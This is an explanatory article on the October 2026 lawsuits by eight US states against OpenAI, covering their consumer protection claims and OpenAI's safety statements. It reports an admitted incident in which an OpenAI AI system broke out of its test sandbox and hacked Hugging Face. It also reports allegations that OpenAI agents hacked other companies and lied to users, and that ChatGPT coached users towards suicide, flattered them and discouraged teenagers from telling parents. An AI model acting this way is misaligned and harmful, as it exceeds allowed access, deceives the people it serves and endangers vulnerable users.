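# The Lawsuits of Eight US States Against OpenAI over ChatGPT's Safety (October 2026)

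## What the eight states filed on 14 October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate lawsuit in their own courts. They accuse OpenAI of harming children and vulnerable adults with ChatGPT and of deceiving the public about its safety. Matthew Bergman, whose law firm represents families in suits against technology companies, called the filings the most significant coordinated action states had ever taken against an AI company, according to the Associated Press article *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true.

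ChatGPT is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to messages that users type or speak. It composes its replies using patterns it learned from a very large amount of text. No employee writes the replies, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. People use ChatGPT for homework, letters and computer code. They also ask it about illness, money and their private troubles, and most of the states' accusations concern these more personal conversations.

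OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The states put its share of the American chatbot market at nearly half. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 and requires users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission. The company also told Levy that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. A small group could still be using it for hours, so the low average settles little about the dependence that the states allege.

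### The plaintiffs and their courts

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. Voters in all eight states elect theirs, which is why the office carries a party label. An attorney general can sue a company in the state's name on behalf of its residents, even if no injured customer has sued. Before suing, the office can usually demand documents and testimony through a subpoena, a binding order to supply evidence. It can also settle a case on terms that change how a company does business. If the case doesn't settle, the office has to persuade a judge or jury.

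Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list the court in which each state filed:

| State | Attorney general | Party | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Kris Mayes | Democratic | Maricopa County Superior Court |
| Arkansas | Tim Griffin | Republican | Faulkner County Circuit Court |
| Idaho | Raúl Labrador | Republican | Ada County District Court |
| Iowa | Brenna Bird | Republican | Polk County District Court |
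| Kansas | Kris Kobach | Republican | Shawnee County District Court |
| Montana | Austin Knudsen | Republican | Lewis and Clark County District Court |
| Nebraska | Mike Hilgers | Republican | Buffalo County District Court |
| West Virginia | JB McCuskey | Republican | Mason County Circuit Court |

"Superior", "circuit" and "district" court are different states' names for an ordinary state trial court. Federal trial courts are also called district courts, but none of the eight states filed in federal court.

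The attorneys general planned the suits together. Bird, Kobach, Hilgers and McCuskey announced theirs side by side at the Iowa Capitol (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Arizona headed its press release *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, and Nebraska and West Virginia used almost the same words about Nebraskans and West Virginians. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Because so much of the text has a common origin, an accusation is not necessarily better supported when all eight states make it.

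Some press accounts, including Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), describe the effort as "bipartisan". The group consists of seven Republican attorneys general and one Democrat, Mayes of Arizona, so the word is accurate, but the group is hardly balanced. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) described it as having "a notable partisan cast" and compared its size with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

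Kobach complained that Congress had deliberated about AI for more than a year while OpenAI inflicted significant harms on citizens. He argued that states should act because their attorneys general have the power to move quickly (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*).

### What the states allege

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which Iowa calls a petition. In it, the plaintiff says what the defendant allegedly did, which laws that broke and what the court should order. A complaint proves nothing by itself. The defendant can deny the facts and can also ask the judge to dismiss the case at the outset. In deciding that request, the judge normally assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. If a state wins at that stage, the court still has not decided what actually happened.

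Some of what the complaints describe is not in dispute, however. The states cite OpenAI's own announcement that one of its AI systems hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Because OpenAI has admitted the break-in, the states do not have to prove it from scratch. The accounts of injured users do not have the same standing. Iowa, for example, repeats allegations from lawsuits by parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and by parents who say it told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe, as Opsahl reported. Including these allegations in Iowa's complaint does not make them better supported.

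The states' central charge is that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it was hurting people. OpenAI's public claims are fairly easy to establish because the company published them, but it is harder to show what its staff knew. For that, the states rely partly on whistleblowers and internal watchdogs, whose warnings, according to Bernard and Hendrix, should have made the company aware of the dangers. The states allege that OpenAI, motivated by profit, hurried from one model to the next with too little safety testing.

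Around this charge the states build several more specific claims:

- On false statements, they say that OpenAI assured parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe, trustworthy and reliable when it had no good basis for doing so.
- On hidden design, they say that OpenAI used imitated feeling and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right, to win people's trust and keep them talking.
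- On harm, they say that ChatGPT fed users' delusions, coached some of them towards suicide and helped others to plan violence, including mass shootings.
- On data, they say that OpenAI collected and used children's personal information without proper consent and without taking adequate steps to find out which users were children.
- On professional advice, they say that ChatGPT gave people dangerous guidance on medical questions and poor guidance on tax.
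- On AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, they say that OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies and lied to users, and that the company should have foreseen it.

The mix of claims varies by state. Arkansas and Montana accuse OpenAI of gathering minors' data unlawfully, while Iowa makes a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. The Associated Press reported that Idaho's lawyers wrote of lost loved ones and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in the same sentence. A court could accept the evidence about individual users and still find nothing to support a claim about civilizational collapse.

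OpenAI replied on the day of the filings that it had built age-specific protections "that many other AI products lack", such as parental controls and reminders to take a break. It conceded that no system can be perfect, and said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. On the agents, it said it was reviewing its models' misbehaviour and had found nothing close to the Hugging Face incident.

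### The legal terms

The states sue mainly under state consumer protection laws, which prohibit deceptive or unfair conduct in the sale of goods and services. A company deceives consumers when it makes a false or misleading statement, or conceals a fact, in a way that is likely to mislead them about something that matters to their choice. For example, a firm that advertises a child's car seat as crash-tested when it never ran the test has deceived its customers, even if no child is ever hurt. Similarly, the states allege that parents let their children use ChatGPT because OpenAI had told them it was safe.

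An unfair practice is conduct that a statute forbids because it harms consumers, even if nobody said anything false. For example, a gym that makes it nearly impossible to cancel a membership may be acting unfairly even though its contract describes the procedure accurately. In ChatGPT's case, the argument would be that a company should not build a product to make teenagers emotionally dependent on it, whatever its advertising says. A state that fails to prove a lie may therefore still be able to prove an unfair practice.

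The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. Judges developed this old common-law claim to address conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health or safety.

Among other remedies, the states are seeking injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys an injunction risks further punishment. According to Stanciuc, the states want orders that would change how ChatGPT works and make OpenAI delete data. They also want to bar the company from developing AI models that can improve themselves unless it can show that such models are safe to build.

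The states are also seeking civil penalties and damages. A civil penalty is money that a defendant pays to the state as punishment, and the statute usually sets a maximum for each violation. The total can therefore depend more on how many violations a court counts than on that maximum. At a hypothetical $10,000 per violation, a thousand violations would cost $10 million and a million would cost $10 billion. Damages compensate for loss rather than punish.

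### Events from 2025 to December 2026

The October filings came after more than a year of letters, investigations and earlier suits.

- 25 August 2025: 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI and other companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).
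- 10 December 2025: Iowa announced a bipartisan letter demanding stronger safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).
- April 2026: Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI's alleged role in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, as Top Class Actions (2026) reported.
- 1 June 2026: Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).
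- 12 June 2026: a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, recounted.
- 3 August 2026: Iowa announced that it was leading 15 states in demanding answers about the hack, in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).
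- August 2026: Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users, and OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, possibly after every incident in the eight complaints, as the Associated Press pointed out.
- September 2026: a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported, and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI.
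- 14 October 2026: the eight states sued, on the same day that private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco.
- 23 October 2026: Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.
- 16 November 2026: California sued over the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's safeguards for advanced models.

With California's suit, at least eleven states had taken OpenAI to court, nine of them under Republican attorneys general and two under Democrats.

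The eight October cases seem to have moved little since they were filed. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling in any of them and no removal (a defendant's transfer of a case from state to federal court). Court records may well contain routine filings that the press didn't report.

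## How state consumer protection law is applied to a chatbot

Most of the states' claims rest on decades-old statutes against false advertising and dishonest selling. To win under these statutes, a state has to prove that OpenAI acted in the course of trade and that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. For deception, the state also has to prove that the misleading statement or concealed fact was important to consumers. As in most civil cases, the state needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

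### What a state has to prove

A state can usually show easily that the conduct it challenges is connected to trade. The Arizona and Iowa statutes cover conduct connected with the sale or advertisement of "merchandise", which in both states includes services. A paid ChatGPT subscription clearly qualifies. But many people use the free version, and OpenAI could argue that it sells them nothing. That argument is weaker where the statute also covers advertising, because a free product can attract paying subscribers. The Kansas statute applies to a "consumer transaction", meaning a sale or other disposal for value, or an attempt to obtain one. Kansas may therefore have more difficulty than Arizona in applying its statute to free accounts.

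The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, said in a 1983 policy statement on deception that it looks for a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. If a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Many state courts follow a similar approach.

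Vague praise of a product, which lawyers call "puffery", is usually lawful because courts assume that sensible buyers discount it. OpenAI could argue that "safe" is puffery, since no product is safe in every use. That argument would be harder to make about a stated age rating or a description of how its staff oversee the product, because a court can check those against the facts.

Unfairness has a different test. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Iowa's statute has a close equivalent, which begins with "substantial, unavoidable injury to consumers", and Arizona's lets courts use federal interpretations as a guide. Kansas instead forbids "unconscionable" practices. Its judges can consider whether a seller took advantage of customers who were unable to protect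 their own interests, which is an obvious argument to make in a case about children.

An unfairness trial could be much broader than a deception trial because it involves weighing ChatGPT's benefits against its harms. OpenAI would be entitled to show how many people ChatGPT helps with schoolwork, illness or loneliness. That evidence would not excuse a false statement, but it could defeat a claim that the product does more harm than good.

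The last requirement for deception is materiality, which means that the point matters to consumers. A parent deciding whether to let a 13-year-old use a chatbot would clearly want to know if it was dangerous. It is less clear that learning about weak security in OpenAI's research tests would have changed the parent's decision.

### Reliance and injury

A parent who sues for ordinary fraud has to show that she saw the company's claim, believed it, acted on it and suffered a loss as a result. State consumer protection statutes remove much of that burden when the attorney general sues. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act forbids deceptive practices "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged", and Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act has almost the same wording. In Kansas, a deceptive act is a violation "whether or not any consumer has in fact been misled".

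These words matter a great deal in a case about a chatbot, because every user has different conversations with it. Iowa can win on deception by showing that OpenAI made a misleading claim about safety to the public. It doesn't have to find parents who let their children use ChatGPT because of what they read on OpenAI's safety pages. It also doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide, which is likely to be among the hardest questions in the families' own lawsuits.

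The states have to prove more for some claims than for others. To prove that a company illegally concealed a fact, Arizona and Iowa must show "intent that others rely" on the concealment. Kansas generally has to show that a company knew, or had reason to know, that its statement was untrue. The warnings from OpenAI's whistleblowers and internal watchdogs could therefore be essential to the concealment claims, while a claim about a plainly false advertisement might succeed without them.

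Injury is also the first element of any unfairness claim. A state that wants OpenAI to repay customers will need a way to work out who paid and what they lost.

### Arizona's five groups of counts

Each count in a complaint is a separate legal claim, so a judge can dismiss one and let the others proceed. Arizona's counts fall into five groups, which Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls a good general guide to the legal theories based on consumer protection law.

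Arizona first alleges that OpenAI misled people with false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, the human oversight behind it and its App Store ratings. This is the most conventional part of the case, because the state compares published claims with evidence of what was true at the time. If the evidence clearly contradicts a claim, it hardly matters that the product is a chatbot.

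In the hidden-design counts, Arizona alleges that OpenAI concealed its use of dark patterns, which are design features that steer users into choices or habits they would not otherwise have chosen. It gives sycophancy and anthropomorphism (making software seem human) as examples, and says OpenAI used them to make people dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that it cannot have concealed a friendly tone, since users see it in every reply they read. Arizona would then need to show that the company concealed something less visible, such as the purpose of the design or what staff knew about its effects.

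Arizona also calls ChatGPT an inherently dangerous and addictive product, and says it was unfair to offer it without adequate testing or age checks. For this claim, Arizona has to prove substantial injury, and the parties will probably argue about whether families could have avoided it. OpenAI can point to its parental controls, and the state can answer that they do little for a parent who doesn't know about the danger or a child who signs up without telling anyone. This theory gives a court the most power over the product, because OpenAI could not fix the problem just by rewriting its advertisements.

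Arizona says it is unfair to offer medical, legal and accounting guidance that is "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate". Pennsylvania brought a related case in May 2026 against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to invented characters. Levy (2026) reported that Pennsylvania accuses the company's chatbots of illegally holding themselves out as doctors. A chatbot's claim to have a medical licence is false, so Pennsylvania's case is fairly simple. Arizona's theory is more ambitious because medical books and websites also give advice without a licence, and the state will need to explain why a chatbot's advice causes an injury that readers of those sources do not suffer.

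The remaining counts concern security failures. Arizona says that OpenAI failed to secure its sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments where it tests AI systems, and hid from consumers the hacking incidents that followed. Iowa and 14 other states had warned in an August letter that the Hugging Face hack might have violated consumer protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Iowa Attorney General.

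One weakness in the concealment part of this theory is that OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face hack in the month it happened. Arizona would have a stronger case if it relied on earlier incidents, or on evidence that OpenAI advertised its security while knowing that its test environments were weak.

### The statutes in the eight complaints

Local news reports and legal commentary identify most of the laws behind the eight suits. *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* (Filips, 2026) describes Arizona's suit as a consumer fraud case. Arkansas is suing eight OpenAI companies under two statutes in a 73-page complaint (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Nebraska is suing under three statutes (KVSH, 2026, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*). Carolino listed the Iowa and Kansas statutes, and Zweifel-Keegan described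 how Montana uses its privacy law.

| State | Consumer protection statute | Other statute | Common-law claims named in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Consumer Fraud Act | None named | None |
| Arkansas | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act | Negligence, defective design, public nuisance |
| Idaho | Described only in general terms | None named | None |
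| Iowa | Consumer Fraud Act | None named | None |
| Kansas | Consumer Protection Act | None named | None |
| Montana | Described only in general terms | Consumer privacy law | None |
| Nebraska | Consumer Protection Act; Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | None |
| West Virginia | Described only in general terms | None named | None |

*McCuskey, other AGs sue OpenAI for deceiving about safety* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that West Virginia accuses OpenAI of violating "state consumer protection laws" but doesn't name them. The state is probably relying on its Consumer Credit and Protection Act. Idaho and Montana also have general consumer protection statutes that would fit the allegations.

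The additional statutes in Arkansas, Montana and Nebraska impose specific duties regarding children's data or the design of online services. A state can enforce such a duty without showing that the company misled anyone.

### Negligence, defective design and public nuisance

Zweifel-Keegan found that some states, "like Arkansas", add common-law claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance to their consumer protection claims. Common-law claims are based on rules developed through judges' decisions rather than statutes.

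Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. Defective design is a claim that a product's maker could have built it more safely and is liable for the injuries that followed. OpenAI may argue that ChatGPT is a service or a form of speech, not a product. Florida faces the same dispute in its June lawsuit. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the lawsuit's ten counts treat ChatGPT as a product and include negligence, gross negligence, a design defect and failure to warn.

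In claims of this kind, the states have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused actual harm, so they lose the main advantage of their consumer statutes. A court may also ask what Arkansas itself lost, since the people who were injured can bring their own cases. The extra claims could still help the state if a judge reads its consumer protection statute narrowly.

Reports disagree about how many of the eight states plead public nuisance. Stanciuc attributes the claim to the states as a group, but the more detailed reports suggest that fewer plead it. Of the eight, Zweifel-Keegan names only Arkansas in connection with nuisance. All five groups of Arizona's counts rest on consumer protection law, and Carolino lists only statutes for Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia. Such lists can be incomplete (Stan's report on Arkansas omits the common-law claims), so another state may also have pleaded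 nuisance, but the evidence does not establish that all eight did.

Two states outside the October group use the public nuisance theory. Florida has asked a court to find that OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT are a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. California made the same accusation in November, according to the Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

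Public nuisance law traditionally covered harms such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. The claim appeals to states because a court can order the defendant to fix the problem or pay for the repair, even if the harm is spread across thousands of people. States and cities used it against opioid manufacturers, with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. That decision does not bind an Arkansas judge, but OpenAI's lawyers could make the same argument about ChatGPT.

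### Why the states do not need an AI statute

Legislatures wrote consumer protection statutes in broad terms because a list of banned practices would soon be out of date. A law against deception in selling "services" covers services that did not exist when the legislature passed it. Iowa's recent lawsuits show how broadly a state can apply such a law. In February 2026 the state sued General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary, which provides connected services in cars, under its Consumer Fraud Act (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). It has also sued TikTok under the act, accusing the company of mislabelling its content as safe for children and seeking a permanent injunction and civil penalties.

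The attorneys general had discussed using the same approach on AI well before October. In February 2025 their national association published an analysis of how existing state laws apply to AI products, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The analysis identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection statutes as the main tools. The underlying principle, according to EPIC, is that no law has an exemption for AI.

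A judge can decide whether OpenAI advertised ChatGPT honestly without defining artificial intelligence or settling how a language model works. The evidence would be the company's statements and records, and what its staff knew.

The statutes are harder to apply to ChatGPT's own replies. If ChatGPT tells a teenager that a dangerous mixture of drugs is safe, the reply is false, but it is not an advertisement, and OpenAI's staff did not write it and may never have seen it. A court could treat the reply as the company's statement, or only as evidence that the company's safety claims were untrue. The states avoid much of this difficulty by focusing on what OpenAI said about ChatGPT and how it designed the product. OpenAI may still invoke its right to free speech and Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

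### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Kentucky tried this approach nine months before the eight states did. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, in Franklin Circuit Court. The complaint is dated 8 January 2026 and has five counts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026).

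Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls Kentucky's suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. That is true only if the term is limited to suits against companies whose main product is a chatbot, because Utah had already sued Snap in 2025, partly over the chatbot in its Snapchat app.

Kentucky's allegations closely resemble Arizona's. The state says that Character Technologies falsely told parents and children that its service was safe for minors. Kentucky also says that the company designed its characters to imitate friendship and empathy, that children could easily get around the age checks, and that some chatbots called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors. The complaint alleges that one child mentioned an intention to commit suicide more than 50 times, and that the service neither told her parents nor tried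 to connect her with help. Of Arizona's five groups of allegations, only the one about security failures has no obvious counterpart in Kentucky's complaint.

In a May 2026 Bloomberg Government article, lawyers at O'Melveny, a firm that defends companies in state investigations, described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own statutes. They predicted a sharp rise in such cases and noted that the private firm representing Kentucky had taken a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation. The lawyers had a professional interest in warning companies about legal risk, but the October suits bore out their prediction.

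The Kentucky case has not shown whether the theory works in court. In a further filing in early October, the state alleged that Character.AI's chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy. As of 7 December 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the allegations in the material it reviewed.

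Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing consumer protection statutes. Kentucky can therefore generally keep pursuing an injunction and a finding of liability, though it would have to wait alongside other creditors to collect money. On the day the eight states sued OpenAI, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. They asked that any sale include protections for children and for users' private chats, and reserved the right to challenge a sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

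### The objection to regulation by lawsuit

Critics say this kind of enforcement sets rules after the fact. No Arizona statute specifies how much testing is adequate or how friendly a chatbot may be, and a jury could decide years later that OpenAI misjudged either one. Because similar claims are before eight courts, juries might also reach different conclusions about the same product. OpenAI touched on part of this complaint when it asked for industry-wide rules.

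The content of the complaints gives the objection some support. Zweifel-Keegan observed that the states' concerns largely match what their legislatures had been debating over the previous year, and that the attorneys general seem to have packaged "a variety of qualms into each lawsuit". A legislature that debates a rule without passing it has made a kind of choice, and an attorney general who then asks a judge for the same rule is bypassing the legislature. Stan reported that Arkansas wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. That would amount to a licensing system for one company that no legislature voted for.

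The states reply, as Kobach did, that people are being hurt now and Congress has only deliberated. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general also wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* contrasts the American reliance on courts and existing statutes with Europe's use of legislation.

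The federal government has taken some action, however. The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025. On the day the eight states sued, it reportedly sent OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. States can also pass their own rules. California requires providers of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial and to have safety procedures for suicide risk.

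The objection is weakest against the false-statement counts, because OpenAI chose its own words about ChatGPT and did not need a new regulation to know that it should not mislead customers. It is also weak where Arkansas and Nebraska rely on statutes their legislatures passed specifically to protect children online. It is much stronger against the claims that ChatGPT is inherently dangerous or a public nuisance, because a judge or jury would have to decide how safe a chatbot should be with very little written law to guide them.

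## The safety statements the states call false

To win on these counts, a state has to show that something OpenAI told the public was misleading. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states accuse the company of keeping up a false appearance of safety through its age ratings, its nonprofit status and a pledge of computing power for safety research, among other things. A court can check some of these statements against records, but others are so general that OpenAI can dismiss them as puffery, the vague praise that the law tolerates.

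### Factual claims and puffery

Whether a phrase counts as puffery can depend on what surrounds it. In 2000 a US appeals court had to decide whether the pizza chain Papa John's could use the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The judges held that the slogan alone was puffery, because nobody can measure whether one pizza is better than another. They also held that it became a factual claim once the chain ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. (Pizza Hut, which had sued, lost anyway because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.)

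The meaning of "safe" can change in the same way. In 2015 a federal judge in California refused to treat Uber's slogan "safest ride on the road" as puffery. Uber had advertised its background checks on drivers, so a passenger could reasonably conclude that its cars were measurably safer than taxis. Neither decision binds the courts in the eight states, but judges there will probably read OpenAI's safety claims in context too.

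The FTC also requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they make it. If a state court follows that rule, the state could win by showing that OpenAI had tested ChatGPT too little to call it safe, even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous it is.

| Statement | Fact or praise? | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe | Depends on the surrounding text | The specific protections OpenAI described |
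| It is suitable for teenagers | Mostly fact | How it responds to teenage users |
| It is rated 12+ or 13+ | Fact | OpenAI's answers to the app store's questions |
| People oversee it | Fact | Who reviews what, and how often |
| OpenAI tests it adequately before release | Fact, if OpenAI gave details | Test records and dates |
| It is "trustworthy and reliable" | Mostly praise | Error rates in the uses OpenAI advertised |
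| OpenAI has a nonprofit mission | Mixed | Corporate records |
| Safety research will get a fifth of certain computing power | Promise | Allocation records and the company's plans in 2023 |

### Safety and suitability for teenagers

OpenAI has been reassuring parents since at least April 2023, when its post *Our approach to AI safety* called protecting children a "critical focus" and cited the company's minimum age for users. The company later published a web page for parents about ChatGPT's parental controls. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed four months before the eight states sued, responds "Not so" to that page in its first numbered paragraph.

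The October complaints make similar accusations. Nebraska says OpenAI misled the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe for minors (Kleiber, *Nebraska AG Hilgers files lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging harm to children*). West Virginia says the company led people to believe that ChatGPT "puts safety first" (Schulz, *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*, 2026). West Virginia is suing under its Consumer Credit and Protection Act, among other laws, and alleges unsafe design and reckless deployment as well as deceptive marketing (News and Sentinel, *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children*, 2026).

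According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached users towards suicide and violence. Arizona also says that it encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. If Arizona can prove that last allegation, it can directly rebut any assurance that parents can supervise their children's use.

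A few terrible conversations would not necessarily make "safe" false, because people call cars and medicines safe while knowing that some users will be harmed. The states need to show either that harm was much more common than parents would have understood, or that a specific protection did not work as OpenAI had described. OpenAI's public replies show how it may defend itself. In June it said it had built "safety for minors directly into our products" (Washington Examiner, *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*). In October it called its protections "industry-leading" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). "Industry-leading" is close to puffery, but whether a particular protection exists and works is a question of fact.

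At the press conference, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also used Altman's words against OpenAI. She quoted him telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, Opsahl reported. The remark suggests that Altman expects some harm, but it is weak evidence of deception because he made it openly, in October 2026, and was speaking about the technology in general.

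Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. To grant this, a judge would probably have to list the forbidden claims, since a ban on just the word "safe" would be hard to apply.

### An age rating in an app store

The age rating is one claim that a court can check. Apple's App Store displays a rating for every app, which Apple determines from the developer's answers to a questionnaire about the app's content. In its guidelines, Apple tells developers to answer honestly and warns that a wrong rating could "trigger an inquiry from government regulators".

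A state would first have to show that the rating was OpenAI's statement. OpenAI could say that Apple assigned the rating. The state could reply that Apple relied on OpenAI's answers, which investigators can obtain by subpoena.

Under Apple's older scale, an app rated 12+ could contain mature or suggestive themes only if they were mild or infrequent. That test is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no fixed content and produces much of its material on request. OpenAI could argue for judging the rating by the typical conversation, while a state could focus on what a curious 12-year-old could easily obtain. Test accounts and chat records would help establish how often ChatGPT produced unsuitable material.

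Importance to consumers should be the easiest part to prove. Parents can set an iPhone to block apps above a chosen age rating, so a higher rating could have kept ChatGPT off some children's phones.

The change in ChatGPT's age rating from 12+ to 13+ probably proves little. Apple replaced its 12+ category with 13+ in 2025, so OpenAI may not have reconsidered the risks. The old rating was lower than OpenAI's own minimum age of 13, but Apple's next category at the time was 17+. An age rating is also not a promise to check anyone's age. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that the free version of ChatGPT has no real age verification. This supports a claim about inadequate safeguards more directly than a claim about a false rating.

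Indiana tried this theory against TikTok in 2022, when it sued over the app's 12+ rating. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2024, holding that users who give TikTok their data in exchange for videos have entered a consumer transaction. The same reasoning could help a state whose statute might otherwise exclude free ChatGPT accounts.

### Human oversight and reliability

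Arizona challenges what OpenAI told people about human oversight. In one public statement on the subject, from August 2025, OpenAI said it sent conversations about harming others to "a small team trained on our usage policies". In October 2026, AsiaOne reported, the company said that outside experts review its policies and ChatGPT's behaviour. Even if both statements are true, a parent could wrongly believe that somebody was watching a child's chats. Arizona would need to show that OpenAI's wording encouraged that mistake, or that the reviewers did less than the company said.

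The phrase "trustworthy and reliable" is harder to test because no chatbot is right every time and the phrase sets no error rate. Florida argues more concretely that OpenAI's advertisements show people using ChatGPT to expand a business or manage their healthcare without disclosing that it makes mistakes and invents information, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). An advertisement about healthcare implies that the product is fit for that use, and a court can check this against evidence about ChatGPT's medical answers.

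### Testing before release

In its April 2023 post, OpenAI said it carried out "rigorous testing" before releasing any new system and had spent more than six months making GPT-4, its newest model at the time, safer before launch. The states say its testing has since been inadequate.

The best-known account of shortened testing concerns the model GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. One member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that it wasn't the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

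In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to test models sometimes had only days. The report also relied largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule partly to automated testing. Faster tests can be as good as slower ones, so the states will need to show what the testers skipped.

OpenAI itself supplied better evidence in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company admitted that it had no specific release test for sycophancy and that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because other results looked good. This admission concerns one update and does not show that OpenAI neglected testing in general.

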